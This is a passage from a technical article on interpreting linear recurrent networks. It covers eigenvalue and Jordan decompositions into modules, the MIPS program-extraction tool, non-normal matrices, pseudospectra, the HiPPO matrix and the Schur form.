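which are equal only if $(a-d)^2 + 4bc = 0$. For a matrix of any size, the corresponding quantity is the discriminant,

$$D = \prod_{i<j} (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^2 ,$$

which is zero exactly when some eigenvalue repeats. Reordering the eigenvalues does not change $D$. It follows that $D$ is a polynomial in the coefficients of $\det(\lambda I - W)$, whose roots are the eigenvalues, and hence a polynomial in the entries of $W$.

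This polynomial is not zero everywhere, because a diagonal matrix with entries $1, 2, \dots, n$ has distinct eigenvalues. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. If we fix all the entries of $W$ but one, then for almost every choice of the fixed entries, only finitely many values of the remaining one make $D$ zero. The matrices with repeated eigenvalues therefore have no volume in the space of all matrices, just as a curve has no area in the plane. Distinct eigenvalues guarantee a full set of eigenvectors, so if the entries of $W$ come from a continuous distribution, $W$ is diagonalisable with probability one. *From random matrices to systems of particles in interaction* (2025) gives this argument for random Hermitian matrices, the complex counterpart of symmetric ones, and notes that it does not depend on the particular distribution.

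Computers store weights with limited precision, so the entries are discrete and repeated eigenvalues do occur. Among the sixteen $2 \times 2$ matrices with entries of 1 or −1, four have a repeated eigenvalue, and none of those four is diagonalisable. The chance of a repeated eigenvalue falls quickly as the matrix grows. According to *Recent progress in combinatorial random matrix theory* (2020), it is at most $2^{-cn}$ for a random discrete $n \times n$ matrix, where $c$ is some positive constant.

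*The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) cites a classical result that an $n \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues on average, and predicts the same number for entries of ±1. A random matrix for 100 neurons therefore has, on average, about 8 real eigenvalues and 46 complex pairs, or 54 modules. With four neurons there are two, three or four modules. Having four requires all the eigenvalues to be real, which has probability $2^{-n(n-1)/4}$ by a formula quoted in *Asymptotics of the real eigenvalue distribution for the real spherical ensemble* (2025), or one in eight for $n = 4$. The three modules in the four-neuron example are therefore not unusual, even though the matrix has no zeros.

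So finding blocks in one matrix is not by itself evidence of modular design. A linear network of 100 neurons probably has about fifty independent modes before training, and only quite unusual training would remove them.

Designers of recurrent layers use this fact. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) replaced the dense matrix of a linear recurrent layer with independent complex modes, because an arbitrarily small change makes any matrix diagonalisable. On one image benchmark, these layers trained about eight times faster than dense ReLU layers, and accuracy rose from 72.2% with a dense linear matrix to 86.5%. The two linear forms can represent nearly the same set of maps, so the gain in accuracy must come from easier training. Rochau shows that many widely used state space models, including all three generations of the Mamba architecture, can be written as independent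 modes in one fixed basis. Their designers chose this form for computational reasons. It doesn't imply that each mode has a separate function, since the readout and the later layers mix the modes again.

This argument applies to a single matrix when any basis is allowed. A random matrix almost never splits along perpendicular directions, and two random matrices almost never split in the same basis, so finding either kind of split would be more informative. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also relies on non-diagonalisable matrices being rare, but notes that diagonalising every input's matrix in the same basis limits the network to operations whose order does not matter.

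A clean split can even obscure the mechanism. Suppose training leaves a five-unit delay line with a stray weight of 0.01 from the last unit back to the first. The eigenvalues, which should all be zero, now satisfy $\lambda^5 = 0.01$ and lie on a circle of radius 0.40. Because they are all different, the eigenvalue method splits the network into three modules, one line and two planes. But the single delay line is a more useful description for a researcher who wants to know what the network does.

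### Which pieces belong together

Even an exact decomposition does not determine which pieces belong together in a larger unit. The four-neuron network has three pieces: the oscillator (eigenvalues $0.8i$ and $-0.8i$), the slow memory ($0.8$) and the fast memory ($0.2$). There are three ways to divide them into two groups, and there is a reason for each. Separating complex from real eigenvalues puts the two memories together. Grouping the pieces driven by an input to neuron 1 puts the oscillator with the slow memory, while using neuron 2 puts it with the fast memory. The 54 pieces of a typical random 100-neuron matrix can be divided into two groups in about nine quadrillion ways.

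No closer study of $W$ can settle the matter. Suppose one designer builds an oscillator and, separately, a two-unit circuit with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose units excite each other and whose eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. Another designer builds a three-unit circuit with eigenvalues $\pm 0.8i$ and $0.2$, and a separate single unit that keeps 0.8 of its value. Each then applies a change of basis to disguise the work. Both can end up with exactly the same four-neuron matrix, because any two matrices with the same distinct eigenvalues are related by a similarity transform. The eigenvalues preserve the pieces but not the designer's plan.

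Evidence for a grouping has to come from elsewhere, starting with the input and readout matrices rewritten in the new basis. A randomly chosen input drives every module with probability one, so a trained network whose input drives only some of them needs an explanation. In the four-neuron network, an input that writes $(1,0,1,0)$ drives only the oscillator, and one that writes $(1,1,-1,-1)$ drives only the two memories. If a network had these two inputs, we would have good reason to group the two memories together. The case would be stronger if one output read only the oscillator and another read only the memories, because the network would then be two smaller networks that share neurons. In practice, the entries that link an input or readout to the other modules will be small rather than zero, so we need to compare them with those of randomly chosen inputs and readouts.

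A meaningful grouping should also stay the same when the weights change slightly. If rounding the weights or training a little longer moves the boundary between two modules, the split is probably an artifact of the exact weight values. Such shifts happen easily when eigenvectors are nearly parallel.

The other kind of evidence is causal. An experimenter runs the network on two different inputs and replaces the component $P_G h$ of the hidden state in one run with the same component from the other. In a linear network this swap cannot disturb the remaining groups, so it tests only a prediction about how the group affects the task. For example, in the network of Foerster and colleagues that tracks two kinds of bracket, transplanting the square-bracket component should change the reported depth of square brackets but not the other count. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*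 (2025) applies both measurement and causal intervention to recurrent networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

### MIPS: from weights to Python

Michaud and colleagues built the Jordan form into an automatic tool called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS trains a small recurrent network on a task, simplifies its weights, identifies the discrete values its hidden state encodes, and searches for formulas that turn the network into a short Python program.

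The networks are slightly more general than the classical kind:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t) .$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are small feedforward networks with ReLU between their layers and a linear last layer. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly, with up to 128 hidden dimensions and five random starts for each size it tries. If $f$ has only one layer, the update is affine, meaning linear apart from an offset: $f(h,x) = Wh + Ux + b$. Any similarity transform of $W$ then leaves another network of the same form, which is what the Jordan step requires. (The paper's description of that step asks for an affine $g$, but its equations need an affine $f$.)

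MIPS then applies five normalisers, always in this order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that, over the training data, it varies equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically more stable, and the next step undoes it.
2. The Jordan step puts $W$ into Jordan form and turns complex pairs into real $2 \times 2$ rotation blocks.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains. A Toeplitz matrix has equal entries along each diagonal, and upper-triangular ones commute with a Jordan block, so they can change the basis without changing the block. MIPS picks one that reduces a column of the input matrix to a single 1 and zeros.
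4. De-biasing removes the part of the offset $b$ that $W$ maps to zero. This part cannot affect later steps, so MIPS moves it into the readout.
5. Quantisation rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.

The Jordan step needs a tolerance, since training never produces exactly equal eigenvalues. Michaud and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-unit delay line in which a stray weight $\delta$ moves the eigenvalues from zero to $\pm\sqrt\delta$. They therefore average eigenvalues that lie within 0.7 of one another. When they look for chains of vectors, they also treat singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) as zero if they are below 0.7. This tolerance is very coarse, but it suits integer tasks, whose ideal eigenvalues are often 0, 1 or −1. In the four-neuron example, it would merge 0.8 and 0.2 into a repeated eigenvalue of 0.5,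 and MIPS would no longer look for separate directions for the two memories.

A network trained to add up the last five numbers shows what the normalisers achieve. Without them, and leaving out constant offsets, the extracted program updates its five variables with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&-1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&-1&-1&-1\\ 0&1&0&0&-1\\ 0&-1&0&0&1\\ 1&1&0&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new value of the second variable depends on four of the five old values, which makes the network's purpose hard to guess. A single input pulse produces an output of 1 for exactly five steps and 0 afterwards, and the fifth power of the matrix is zero. The matrix is therefore similar to a single Jordan block of size five. After normalisation, the first variable stores the new number, each of the others copies the one before it, and the output is the sum of all five.

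Once the weights are simple, MIPS collects the hidden states that occur in the data. It tests whether they lie on a regular grid, which would represent a list of integers, or form $2^b$ clusters, which would represent $b$ bits. With an affine update and integer inputs, the grid directions are columns of the matrices $W^kU$, so MIPS can read them from these matrices. It then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the transitions between states and the outputs. For binary addition, the program rediscovered the usual method with a carry bit, and Michaud and colleagues formally verified a translation of it.

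### What MIPS solved

In 2024, MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that it produced a program with 100% accuracy for each. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The benchmark excludes tasks that the networks failed to learn. In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. They attribute most failures either to hidden states that were too noisy or nonlinear to form a clean grid, or to networks that used continuous quantities, such as those that find the most frequent number.

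The requirement that the update be affine seems to matter a great deal. The published list of network sizes appears to have the columns for $f$ and $g$ swapped, because as printed, a network with one hidden number, an affine update and a tiny readout keeps track of a running maximum, which is impossible. With the columns swapped back, 24 of the 62 networks have an affine update, and MIPS solved 22 of those tasks but only 10 of the other 38. The affine tasks are also easier in other ways, so the difference is not all due to the Jordan step. The programs listed for the benchmark include the tangled version of the five-number sum, so the total of 32 solved tasks does not measure what the normalisers add.

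The benchmark also doesn't test how well the method separates modules. Six of the 24 affine networks have one hidden dimension, so there is nothing to split. Going by the task definitions and the published programs, 17 of the remaining 18 are single modules: 14 are delay lines, two are the position-and-velocity block, and one, a mass on a spring, is an oscillator that turns by 60 degrees per step. Only the last, a particle in a magnetic field, has a matrix that splits, with eigenvalues $1+i$, $1-i$, $1$ and $1$. MIPS failed on it, perhaps because the velocity grows 32-fold in ten steps. Its successes on affine networks therefore show only that a change of basis can make a single linear mechanism readable.

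When the update is not affine, MIPS computes $W$ "as though the nonlinearities have been removed". If $f$ has two layers with weights $M_1$ and $M_2$, this means taking $W = M_2M_1$ and ignoring the ReLU between them. The change of basis still preserves the network's behaviour, because the linear layers on either side of the hidden state absorb $A$ and $A^{-1}$. A classical tanh network has no such layer between the nonlinearity and the state. But the Jordan form now describes a linear map that the network may never apply. For numbers that are not negative, a running maximum can be computed in two ways:

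$$\max(h,x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(h-x) = \text{ReLU}(h) + \text{ReLU}(x-h) .$$

Deleting the ReLUs turns the middle expression into $h$, so $W = 1$, which means perfect memory. It turns the expression on the right into $x$, so $W = 0$, which means no memory. With the ReLUs in place, the two networks behave identically, and neither value of $W$ describes that behavior.

### Later methods

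Much of the later work on extracting programs and automata avoids choosing a basis. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) assigns a state to every input sequence and merges states once the network maps them to the same hidden vector for every possible next input. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) either groups hidden states that lie close together or trains the network towards deterministic transitions. Both methods produce a finite-state machine, which treats each hidden state as a point. Two independent bits therefore appear as four states, and recovering the two bits is a separate problem. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates transformers, which have no recurrent matrix, into a small language of sequence operations.

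*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to MIPS, avoids this problem by using a transformer that keeps every intermediate result as a separate number. Its attention heads copy single values from earlier positions, and small subnetworks do arithmetic on two values at a time. Training gradually restricts each part to specific inputs, so the variables never become entangled. On 24 integer tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, compared with the 21 that Zhang and colleagues list for MIPS. The method also recovered programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle, but reached only 2% accuracy on the magnetic field task. However, tasks that carry a state over many steps may need a deeper network for longer sequences.

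One of their experiments shows how loosely a task determines the number of modes. For the spring, the model usually found the recurrence

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t ,$$

whose eigenvalues are the complex pair of the oscillator. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent outputs from the model, it found

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

instead. The eigenvalues of this recurrence are the same pair and an additional −1, a mode that would change sign at every step. If the system starts from rest, the two recurrences produce identical outputs, because the combination $x_t + x_{t-1}$ cancels the extra mode exactly. A researcher who counted modes would find one module in the shorter program and two in the longer, for the same spring.

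## Non-normal matrices and fragile splits

The eigenvalue method returns a full set of modules even when their directions are almost parallel. A tiny change in the weights can then merge two modules or remove the split, while the network behaves much as before. A split is therefore less trustworthy when the angles between the eigenvectors are small.

### Normality and the eigenvector condition number

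A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. For a real matrix this is equivalent to $WW^T = W^TW$, which is easy to check without computing eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices, rotations and the four-neuron network are all normal. *Kac-Rice inspired approach to non-Hermitian random matrices* (2025) gives another test for matrices with distinct eigenvalues. The rows of $V^{-1}$, called left eigenvectors, measure how much of each mode a state contains. Such a matrix is normal exactly when each left eigenvector points along the matching right eigenvector, which is a column of $V$.

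The eigenvector condition number, $\kappa_V(W)$, measures how far a matrix is from being normal. It is the smallest condition number of any eigenvector matrix $V$ that diagonalises $W$. It equals 1 for a normal matrix and is infinite for one that is not diagonalisable (Banks, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019, *Gaussian Regularization of the Pseudospectrum and Davies' Conjecture*). It also limits how far the eigenvalues can move when the weights change by a matrix $E$, because every new eigenvalue lies within $\kappa_V(W)\,\|E\|$ of an old one, by a theorem of Bauer and Fike.

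### Two memories 5.7 degrees apart

Consider a linear network of two neurons with the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.8, suggest two memories that fade at slightly different rates. The eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, which are 5.7 degrees apart, and $\kappa_V(W)$ is about 20. The powers of the matrix are

$$W^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & 10\,(0.9^k - 0.8^k) \\ 0 & 0.8^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

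If neuron 2 starts at 1 and neuron 1 at 0, neuron 1 rises through 1, 1.7, 2.17, 2.47 and 2.63 to a peak of about 2.69 at step 6, and does not fall below 1 until step 22. Transient growth is this temporary rise in activity when every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues would shrink every state to at most 53% of its initial length in six steps.

The modules' own coordinates explain where the growth comes from. The starting state is

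$$(0,1) = 10\,(1,0) - 10\,(1,-0.1),$$

a vector of length 1 written as the difference of two vectors about ten times as long. Each of the two shrinks steadily, exactly as an independent memory should. But the second shrinks faster, so by step 6 the coefficients are 5.31 and −2.62. They no longer cancel, and the difference shows up on neuron 1. Neither module has grown at any point.

Neither module coordinate affects the other's update, but if the two neurons' activities are uncorrelated and equally variable, the coordinates have a correlation of −0.995. An error of 0.01 in the recorded activity of neuron 2 shifts both coordinates by 0.1. Causal experiments also become less reliable. Suppose a researcher tests the 0.8 module by deleting its component from the state $(0,1)$. The result is $(10,0)$, which is ten times as long as the original state and probably unlike any state the network reaches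 in normal use.

The split also depends on the lower-left weight being almost exactly zero:

| Lower-left weight | Eigenvalues | Modules | Neuron 1 at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.8 | two memories | 2.69 |
| −0.0025 | 0.85, twice | one Jordan block | 2.66 |
| −0.005 | 0.85 ± 0.05i | one slow oscillator | 2.63 |

With the weight at −0.0025, the only invariant line runs through $(1,-0.05)$, and no basis separates the network into two parts. Both eigenvalues have moved by 0.05, which is twenty times the change in the weight and almost exactly the maximum allowed by the Bauer–Fike theorem. The same change to a normal matrix could move its eigenvalues by at most 0.0025. Rounding this network's weights to two decimal places turns it back into the network with two modules.

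The two networks in the table behave differently only after many steps. At step 50, neuron 1's activity is 0.051 in the first network and 0.017 in the second, but by then little activity is left in either. So the number of modules depends on a weight that hardly affects the network's behavior.

Trained networks can easily end up in this situation. Orhan and Pitkow's networks, described earlier, started out normal and became non-normal during training. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019) deliberately allowed for this in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*. Their design keeps the eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value but doesn't require the eigenvectors to be perpendicular. Training kept the matrix normal on tasks that suit orthogonal matrices, but made it non-normal on tasks that required continuing computation on the input, where the network did better than orthogonal ones. Brain-like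 constraints can have a similar effect. According to Ahmadian, Fumarola and Miller (2013) in *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity*, a matrix in which each neuron only excites or only inhibits others can be far less normal than a fully random one.

Kerg and colleagues point out that two matrices with the same eigenvalues behave alike in the long run but can differ greatly at first. In one of their examples, each unit in a chain of 100 passes 1.05 times its value to the next. The chain's weight matrix has only zero eigenvalues, but a pulse at the first unit grows about 125-fold by the time it reaches the last unit, 99 steps later, and then disappears at the next step.

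### What the pseudospectrum adds

Eigenvalues describe one exact matrix, whereas the pseudospectrum also takes in the matrices close to it. For a positive number $\varepsilon$, it is the set of complex numbers $z$ that are eigenvalues of $W + E$ for some $E$ with $\|E\| < \varepsilon$. Banks and colleagues give two equivalent conditions:

$$\|(zI - W)^{-1}\| > \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sigma_{\min}(zI - W) < \varepsilon ,$$

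where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. One can therefore map the pseudospectrum by computing $\sigma_{\min}$ at a grid of points.

The pseudospectrum of a normal matrix consists of discs of radius $\varepsilon$ around the eigenvalues, but that of a non-normal matrix can be much larger. In a delay line of 100 units, a stray weight of one millionth, placed like the one in the earlier five-unit line, moves the eigenvalues from 0 to a circle of radius 0.87. For any $\varepsilon$ above one millionth, the pseudospectrum covers the whole disc inside that circle.

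The pseudospectrum helps in deciding which modules to separate. If it falls into disconnected pieces for some $\varepsilon$, each piece keeps the same number of eigenvalues under every perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$, because eigenvalues move continuously as the weights change and cannot jump between pieces. A researcher can set $\varepsilon$ to the size of the rounding error, or of the change over the last stretch of training, and treat the eigenvalues in each piece as a group. In the two-neuron network, the pieces around 0.9 and 0.8 have already joined when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0025, so the two memories belong in one block unless the error in the weights is smaller than that.

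The pseudospectrum also reveals transient growth. Suppose no power of $W$ stretches any vector by more than a factor $M$. For $|z| > 1$,

$$(zI - W)^{-1} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{W^k}{z^{k+1}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|(zI-W)^{-1}\| \le \frac{M}{|z|-1} .$$

Rearranging gives $M \ge (|z|-1)\,\|(zI-W)^{-1}\|$ for every $z$ outside the unit circle. In the two-neuron network, the norm of the inverse at $z = 1.17$ is about 10.97, so some state must grow by a factor of at least 1.86. The actual maximum is 2.76.

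Inputs can bring out similar effects. Ahmadian and colleagues note that a non-normal network may respond strongly to an input frequency that is not close to any of the natural frequencies given by its eigenvalues. Someone looking for an oscillating module behind such a response would not find one.

### Random matrices

Nearly parallel eigenvectors are rare in small random matrices and ordinary in large ones. To measure this, scale the left eigenvectors $L_i$ and right eigenvectors $R_i$ so that $L_i^* R_i = 1$, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The overlaps are then

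$$O_{ij} = (L_i^* L_j)(R_j^* R_i) .$$

In a normal matrix every $O_{ii}$ is 1 and all the other overlaps are 0. In the two-neuron network, $O_{11}$ and $O_{22}$ are both 101 and $O_{12}$ is −100. A small change in the weights can move the $i$-th eigenvalue by up to $\sqrt{O_{ii}}$ times the size of the change, as Würfel, Crumpton and Fyodorov (2023) explain in *Mean left-right eigenvector self-overlap in the real Ginibre ensemble*. The projector onto the $i$-th mode can stretch a state by up to the same factor.

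Chalker and Mehlig began the study of these quantities in 1998 with *Eigenvector statistics in non-Hermitian random matrix ensembles*. They took $N \times N$ matrices of independent complex Gaussian entries with variance $1/N$, whose eigenvalues spread evenly over the unit disc. For an eigenvalue at $z$ inside the disc, the average overlap in a large matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[O_{ii}] \approx N\,(1 - |z|^2) .$$

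We would expect this growth with $N$ if the left and right eigenvectors were unrelated random directions. Two random directions in $N$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the vectors have to be long for their inner product to equal 1. Overlaps between neighbouring eigenvalues are around $-N$, and each mode's overlaps, including the one with itself, add up to 1. Large coordinates that nearly cancel, as in the two-neuron network, are therefore normal in a big random matrix.

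Chalker and Mehlig also showed that, as a consequence, the mean squared movement of an eigenvalue is about $N$ times what it would be in a Hermitian matrix when the matrix changes at random. They also found that in a network evolving in continuous time at the edge of stability, the average squared length of the state falls off as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Perpendicular eigenvectors with the same eigenvalues would give $1/\sqrt{t^3}$, which is smaller by a factor of $t$.

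Hardly any individual modes are well behaved, which averages alone could not show. Bourgade and Dubach (2018), in *The distribution of overlaps between eigenvectors of Ginibre matrices*, proved that the ratio of $O_{ii}$ to $N(1-|z|^2)$ converges to a fixed distribution with density $e^{-1/t}/t^3$. This density vanishes extremely fast near zero, so an overlap far below $N$ is very unlikely except near the edge of the disc.

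The two-neuron example is unusual for its size. Chalker and Mehlig found the exact distribution of the overlap for a random complex matrix of size two, which implies that the chance of an overlap above 101 is about one in 40,000. For $N = 100$ and an eigenvalue halfway between the centre of the disc and its edge, the chance is about one in six under the limiting distribution. The median overlap there is about 45, so a typical projector can stretch a state almost sevenfold.

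Recurrent weights are real, which makes modes with real eigenvalues more fragile. Würfel and colleagues showed that in a large real Gaussian matrix, complex eigenvalues away from the real axis have the same average overlap as in a complex Gaussian matrix. For real eigenvalues, an earlier result of Fyodorov implies that very large overlaps are so common that the average is infinite. *Universal Eigenvector Statistics of Non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2026) extends the calculation of overlaps to ten symmetry classes.

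Most of the fifty or so modules in a random matrix for 100 neurons are therefore fragile in this way. If a network starts from Gaussian weights, we can't infer anything about what it has learned from large overlaps after training. Overlaps close to 1 would be surprising, and would be some evidence that training had separated the modules.

### The HiPPO matrix

Near-parallel eigenvectors can also come from careful design. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, a state space model whose recurrent matrix starts as the HiPPO matrix. This matrix makes the hidden state store the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the whole input so far. In an earlier model of the same family, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98% at recognising handwritten digits read as a sequence of pixels.

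The layer is defined in continuous time, but converting it to discrete steps leaves the eigenvectors as they are. After a change of sign and a rescaling of the coordinates, the upper-left corner of the matrix and its eigenvectors are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -3 & 3 & 0 \\ -1 & 3 & -5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 6 & 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

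The eigenvalues of a HiPPO matrix of size 64 are the integers from 1 to 64. Judged only by these well-separated eigenvalues, the matrix looks ideal for splitting into 64 independent memories, each fading at its own rate.

The eigenvectors rule this out in practice. Gu and colleagues proved that, counting rows and columns from zero, the entries of $V$ are the binomial coefficients

$$V_{ij} = \binom{i+j}{i-j},$$

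some of which grow roughly as $2^{4N/3}$. At size 64, which they used on a benchmark of long sequences, the entry in row 63 and column 21 is $\binom{84}{42}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$. Ordinary double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so adding the modes back together would leave only rounding error. Choosing other lengths for the eigenvectors does not help, because their condition number grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

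The layer does mathematically contain 64 memories, but splitting it into them describes it poorly. Its coordinates together describe one curve, and the modes reproduce that curve only by summing very large terms that mostly cancel.

Gu and colleagues found a better way to describe the HiPPO matrix, as a normal matrix minus a matrix of rank one, which is the product of a single column and a single row. In a perpendicular complex basis, the layer is then a set of oscillating modes that all decay at the same rate. They are coupled through a single number, which every mode contributes to and which feeds back into every mode.

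Later models called S4D and S5 drop the shared channel, which leaves independent modes but a different system. In *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) studied the difference. For any given smooth input, S4D's outputs at initialization approach S4's as the state grows, but at every fixed state size the two clearly differ on some inputs. In one test, they trained both models to estimate the amplitude of sine waves with frequencies up to 80. For frequencies above 80, S4D's estimate fell below −4 as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1, while S4, which keeps the coupling between modes, did much better.

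### Perturbing the matrix first

There is a way around bad eigenvectors: use those of a slightly different matrix. The mathematician E. Brian Davies conjectured in 2007 that a small perturbation is always enough to bring the condition number under control, and Banks and colleagues proved it. For every complex $n \times n$ matrix $W$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a matrix $E$ with $\|E\| \le \delta\|W\|$ and

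$$\kappa_V(W + E) \le 4n^{3/2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For 100 neurons and a perturbation of 1%, the bound is about 404,000. The previous best general bound, due to Davies, is $10^{198}$. The dependence on $\delta$ is close to the best possible, since a Jordan block still has a condition number of at least order $1/\delta^{1-1/n}$ after any perturbation of size $\delta$.

The proof adds a complex Gaussian matrix, scaled by $\delta$, to a matrix of norm at most 1. Any given point $z$ then lies in the pseudospectrum with probability at most $n^2\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, which limits the pseudospectrum's average area. For very small $\varepsilon$, the pseudospectrum is close to a set of discs with radii $\varepsilon\sqrt{O_{ii}}$ around the eigenvalues, so its area is about $\pi\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of the overlaps. A small area therefore limits the overlaps, which in turn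 limits $\kappa_V$.

The noise in this proof is complex, and adding it to a recurrent matrix would give complex weights. Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020) closed the gap in *On the real Davies' conjecture*. They proved that for a real matrix there is a real perturbation with

$$\kappa_V(W+E) \le C\,n^2\,\delta^{-1}\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the matrix.

Yu and colleagues applied the idea to the HiPPO matrix and called it perturb-then-diagonalise. They searched for a small perturbation $E$ that keeps the condition number small, rather than using random noise, and then started training from the diagonal form of the perturbed matrix. With the input and readout scaled to norm 1, the layer's response to any frequency differs from that of the original by at most about $(2\ln n + 4)\,\|E\|$ when $E$ is small. For a state of size 64, this bound is about $12\,\|E\|$.

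The resulting models averaged 86.6% and 87.6% on the long-sequence benchmark, compared with 84.9% for S4D and 87.5% for S5. The perturbations were less than 10% of the size of the HiPPO matrix. The first model also stayed accurate on images to which Yu and colleagues had added sine-wave noise chosen to make S4D fail.

This is enough for someone building a layer, because only the layer's behaviour matters. It is less useful to someone interpreting a network. They get a diagonal network that closely imitates the original over its range of inputs, in coordinates that a computer can handle, but its modes belong to $W + E$. Yu and colleagues state that the new diagonal entries do not approximate the eigenvalues of the HiPPO matrix. A different $E$ of the same size can give different modes. The bound can also be too weak to be useful by itself. For example, a condition number of 404,000 could turn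 single-precision rounding errors into errors of about 2%.

In the two-neuron network, two small perturbations both improve the conditioning of the eigenvectors but lead to contradictory conclusions about the modules. Changing the lower-left weight from 0 to 0.05, about 3% of the norm of $W$, reduces the eigenvector condition number from 20 to 4.4. The network then consists of two memories, one of which grows by 8% per step. Changing the weight to −0.05 instead reduces the condition number to 4.6, but the network becomes a single decaying oscillator that turns by 14 degrees per step.

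When perturbations of a plausible size change modes like this, keeping those modes together in one block is safer. This can be done either by looking for the best-conditioned basis that separates the blocks or by using an orthogonal basis and accepting one-way couplings between them.

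## The Schur form and one-way couplings

An orthogonal change of basis has condition number 1, so it never magnifies an error in the hidden state. It cannot make every matrix diagonal, but it can make any real matrix triangular or very nearly so. The result is the real Schur decomposition,

$$W = Q\,T\,Q^{T}.$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and each column is a pattern of activity across the neurons. The matrix $T$ is the Schur form of $W$, with $1 \times 1$ or $2 \times 2$ blocks along its diagonal and only zeros below them.

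The lecture notes *The Schur decomposition* build the complex Schur form one column at a time. The first basis vector is a unit eigenvector, and perpendicular unit vectors complete the basis. In this basis, the first column of the matrix is the eigenvalue followed by zeros. The construction then repeats this step on the smaller matrix in the lower right corner until nothing is left. The real version handles each complex conjugate pair of eigenvalues in a single step, using any two perpendicular unit vectors in the pair's invariant plane.

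Each block of size one is a real eigenvalue of $W$, and each block of size two has a complex pair as its eigenvalues. The entries above the blocks are couplings between patterns. Write $z = Q^{T}h$ for the amount of each pattern in the hidden state. If all the blocks have size one, the linear update without input reads

$$z_{i,t} = \lambda_i\, z_{i,t-1} + \sum_{j>i} T_{ij}\, z_{j,t-1}.$$

The last pattern evolves on its own. The one before it depends only on itself and the last, and so on up to the first pattern, which can depend on all of them.

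The two-neuron network of the previous section, with rows $(0.9, 1)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, is already in Schur form. Its patterns are the neurons themselves, and a coupling of strength 1 runs from neuron 2 to neuron 1. An error in the recorded activity of neuron 2 grew tenfold in the eigenvector basis but keeps its size here. The temporary growth in neuron 1's activity is also easier to explain, because neuron 2 drives neuron 1 for as long as neuron 2's own activity lasts.

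### When the couplings vanish

A normal matrix has no couplings in its Schur form. To see why, cut $T$ into four parts at any point between two diagonal blocks:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} T_{11} & T_{12} \\ 0 & T_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $W$ is normal, so is $T$, and the upper left part of $TT^{T} = T^{T}T$ reads

$$T_{11}T_{11}^{T} + T_{12}T_{12}^{T} = T_{11}^{T}T_{11}.$$

The diagonal entries on the two sides of the equation have the same sum. Since $T_{11}T_{11}^{T}$ and $T_{11}^{T}T_{11}$ have equal diagonal sums, the diagonal entries of $T_{12}T_{12}^{T}$ must sum to zero. That sum is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $T_{12}$, so every entry of $T_{12}$ is zero.

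In the complex Schur form, where every diagonal block has size one, the converse holds as well: no couplings means a normal matrix. The real form has a catch, because a block of size two can itself be non-normal. With a lower-left weight of −0.005, the two-neuron network is a slow oscillator, and its real Schur form is a single block,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 1.0025 \\ -0.0025 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix},$$

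with no coupling outside it. The strong one-way influence is still there, but it now sits inside the block. So a real matrix is normal exactly when its Schur form has no couplings and every block of size two is a rotation multiplied by a number.

A formula in *What Is a Schur Decomposition?* (2022) catches both kinds of non-normality and does not require finding $Q$. If $N$ is the part of the complex Schur form above the diagonal, then

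$$\|N\|_F^2 = \|W\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2 ,$$

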